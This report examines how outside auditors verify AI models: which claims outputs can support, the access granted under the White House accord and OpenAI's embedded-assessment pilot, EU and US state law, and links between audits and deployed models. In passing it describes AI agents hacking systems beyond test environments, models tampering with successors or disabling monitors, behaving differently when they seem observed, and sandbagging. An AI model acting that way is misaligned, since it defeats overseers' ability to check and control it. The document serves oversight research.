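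Some claims are about the process itself. Suppose a bank says its model did not use race when it rejected a loan application. If the application has a field for race, an auditor can change that field and resubmit the application. A different decision would show that the claim is false, but if the decision stays the same, the model could still have used a stand-in for race, such as the applicant's postcode.

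Suppose two models don't receive the applicant's race. Model A rejects people from a certain postcode because house prices there are low. Model B uses the postcode to predict the applicant's race, and rejects the same people because of that prediction. The two models could agree on every possible application, including ones an auditor invents, so comparing their decisions could not tell them apart. This difference is irrelevant if the law concerns only unequal outcomes, but it could decide the case if the law forbids using race. The auditor would then need evidence from the models' internals or from the bank's development records.

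Lindsey writes that investigations of AI incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Output tests can still help. For example, researchers replayed Mythos 5's attack with edited notes to see whether it acted as it did because it believed the maintainer was simulated.

### Matching evidence to claims

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as judging whether evidence supports a stated claim, using a defined scope and criteria. The table applies this to seven common claims. "Outputs" here means only the answers a model returns.

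| Claim | Are outputs enough? | What else to observe | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a certain average accuracy on a known population | Yes, with a large random sample and reliable correct answers | How the auditor chose the sample, and who is missing from it | Accuracy for small groups, or after the population changes |
| The model has no rare failures | No, but they can limit the likely failure rate on similar inputs | Real use, incident reports, training data and targeted searches for triggers | Failures too rare or too well hidden to find |
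| The model has no latent capability of a certain kind | No, though they can show that it has one | Performance after further training, and the history of the weights | Whether a better method would draw the capability out |
| Each run costs no more than a certain amount | No | Tokens, time, energy, tool calls and the code that enforces limits | Costs outside those limits, such as scripts left running |
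| The agent takes no unauthorised actions | No | Written permissions, a log the agent can't edit, and the environment before and after | Unlogged effects on other people's systems, and future runs |
| The model's stated reasoning is honest | No | The reasoning trace, tests with planted hints, and changes to the trace or activations | Influences that neither the trace nor the tools reveal |
| This is the same model as the one approved | No, though they can reveal a difference | The weights, settings and surrounding software, with evidence of what actually ran | Occasional substitution, and changes between checks |

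Even average accuracy can be hard to establish, because an auditor may lack data on the right people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that audits with incomplete data are more likely to underestimate differences between groups. Synthetic data, which is generated by a program to resemble real records, tends to hide these differences too. The institute therefore recommends taking a worrying disparity seriously even when the data is imperfect, but a finding of no disparity deserves more caution.

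For any of these claims, readers also need to know what access and methods the auditor used. Casper and colleagues, who consider black-box access insufficient, conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without this information. For example, a finding of no unauthorised actions is much weaker evidence if the auditor read only the agent's final messages.

An auditor with the weights can check that a model is the approved one by calculating a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that in practice changes whenever any part of the file changes. A matching hash shows that the company has the approved file, but not that its servers use that file to answer customers. Block describes a chess player who appears brilliant against two grandmasters at once because he copies each one's moves and plays them against the other. A company could similarly forward customers' requests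 to another developer's model. An auditor who tested the service would then be testing the other model, and the results would stop applying as soon as the company stopped forwarding requests.

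## What access do auditors get?

By December 2026, six leading AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors, and OpenAI had started to let some into its offices. The companies still decide most of what these auditors can observe. European law lets regulators demand access to a model, and Illinois law requires annual audits, but neither law is known to give auditors a right to activations, weights or complete training records.

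### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the Trump administration. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force.

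*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the steps for AI companies in a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

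The list doesn't include traces, logs, activations, weights or training records, and the auditors have no set date to finish by. The list would let a company meet the deadline by hiring a firm that only sends prompts and reads replies.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Two companies had already promised more. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

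Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that auditors should work inside companies because tests just before release come too late. A misaligned model could do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. An auditor who tests only the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) can't observe the model's internal use or these procedures.

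OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on OpenAI's terms, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on the terms that the nonprofit research lab Transluce published.

| Assessor | What it is assessing | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour |
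| Goodfire | Training runs, to help monitor, debug and align them | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and evaluation runs, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, raw reasoning traces, transcripts, selected internal tests, safety documents |

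This is far more than black-box access, but only Goodfire's assessment centres on the models' internals. That assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December and can use some of their own tools. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

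Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will see it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Only a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The public report will therefore leave out models in internal use, which is the stage where Apollo expects some of the most severe risks.

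Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This last restriction could be serious. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none.

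In September, OpenAI set out what it wants from outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them.

### The dispute over Apollo's assessment

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff were to spend four months at OpenAI. They planned to test four claims:

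1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that the statement was a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued.

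Chen's reply concerns only the initial access, so OpenAI may intend to widen it later, but Chen doesn't specify what Apollo will get. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, judged the access insufficient to assess Apollo's four claims.

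If the scope stayed as narrow as Meinke describes, Apollo could at best test part of the first claim for one model. Training records can't show whether a model later tried to disable a monitor during internal use, so an assessor would need records of what the model did during that use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around a developer's specific safety claims, which makes it easier to spot when the available records can't test a claim.

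### What European law allows

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models to check a company's compliance with the Act when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send requests to another.

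Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 does not mention traces, activations or weights. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" may cover them, but a company could dispute that.

EU law on online platforms is more explicit. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, note that audits of very large platforms under the Digital Services Act include access to source code and all data relevant to the audit.

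The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable versions, those versions' reasoning traces where available, and the versions with the fewest safeguards, which can show what the model is able to do when it doesn't refuse. The company can provide this access through an API, on its premises or on hardware it supplies, so evaluators can't insist on a copy of the weights.

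The Commission may soon use its powers against Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission might be able to examine a released model but not the records of the test that went wrong.

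### Audits under US state laws

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (October 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. The law also sets requirements for access and for keeping and publishing the results. The coalition, an advocacy group that offered input on the bill's wording, describes these requirements only in general terms, so its account doesn't show whether an auditor can demand traces or activations.

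California and Virginia have focused on who may carry out audits. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an audit. Its companion, SB 813, has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for auditors. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to study how to license auditors and recommend legislation. Standards would fill a gap because, as Krywko notes, nobody has agreed what a rigorous AI audit involves.

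California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises on how to put this into practice. It identifies several early choices that will shape the system for years, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their published safety frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

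The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Information about incidents matters especially for side effects. The Philadelphia police did not learn about Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them, and an official who receives only a company's description of its safety practices would not learn of such an event either.

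### Letting auditors in without losing the weights

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and training records may contain trade secrets. Tlaie and Farrell warn that remote evaluations are vulnerable to theft, tampering and leaks, including by hostile governments.

One remedy is de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. For example, an auditor could write a probe and send it to the company. The company's server would apply the probe to the model's activations and return only the scores.

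This helps because a model's weights are far larger than the results of an audit. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, take up 140 gigabytes. Probe scores for 10,000 replies, at four bytes each, take up 40 kilobytes. If the company limited the auditor's outgoing data to 100 megabytes a day, the auditor could send out all the scores in one day but would need 1,400 days to smuggle out the weights. The limit wouldn't protect a secret that fits in one sentence, such as an unusual training method, so companies also need confidentiality agreements.

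Tlaie and Farrell recommend combining such contracts with technical protections, including secure enclaves and differential privacy. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator can't normally read. It can protect the auditor as well as the company by hiding the test questions, which the company could otherwise use to train its model. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any single record.

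Auditors can also work on the company's premises. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called this the preferred format but considered it unfeasible. Transluce is now set to use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides on site. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that this arrangement allows deeper access under stronger security. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

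Working on site may make auditors less independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. These may reduce the risk, but they can't stop assessors from becoming friends with the people they assess.

In August 2026, Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI company, the models tended to give more cautious answers and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. An auditor who tests a model from a company account should therefore repeat some of the tests as an ordinary customer.

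### Is the audited model the one in service?

An auditor may examine one version of a model while customers use another. In February 2026, Apollo Research tested a "near-final checkpoint" of GPT-5.3-Codex, which it described on its *Scheming research* page as representative of the finished model. The checkpoint may well have been representative, but even a little further training can matter, as it did in the sandbagging exercise.

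Engineers already have tools that could link an audit to the model in service:

1. The auditor calculates a hash of everything that affects the replies, including the weights, standing instructions, filters and settings, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check which version the auditor approved.
2. When a server loads the model, a security chip calculates the hash again and signs a report of the result. Engineers call this remote attestation.
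3. The company records every change in a log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. If someone alters an old entry, the later entries no longer match, provided that the auditor has kept a copy of a later hash.
4. The auditor returns at unpredictable times and compares the public service with the approved version, using statistical tests like those that can detect a substituted model.

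The repeated checks matter because the first three steps don't cover a server that the company leaves out of the system. Suppose a company serves an unapproved version on 5% of days, and the auditor's test always recognises it. One check a year, on a random day, has a 5% chance of catching that version, while 52 checks on random days have about a 93% chance of catching it at least once.

Annual audits leave long gaps. If a company changes its model a month after an audit, customers could use the new version for 11 months before the next audit. Illinois requires a transparency report before a company deploys a new or modified frontier model, but that report comes from the company rather than an auditor.

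### Evidence that no auditor is guaranteed

Auditors' access to reasoning traces is better protected than their access to any other kind of procedural evidence. Transluce has negotiated access to these traces, and companies that sign the European code promise them to outside evaluators. This access still depends on a company choosing to make an agreement or sign the code.

Auditors are less assured of access to activations. Goodfire can study the internals of OpenAI's models because OpenAI invited it to, but neither the White House deadlines nor Article 92 mentions activations. They also don't mention permission to train a model further to look for hidden abilities.

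OpenAI's terms on training history refer to "selected" checkpoints and "relevant" data. An assessor who receives only part of the history can report a problem found there but can't rule out problems in the rest. For example, a distilled model might have inherited a trait from a teacher model whose records the assessor never received.

None of the announced terms gives auditors a complete log of what agents did during internal use, figures for the time, energy and money each run used, or proof that the audited version is the one customers receive. The Illinois access rules could turn out to cover some of this. Apollo and Transluce can at least explain publicly how limits on their work affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI declined.
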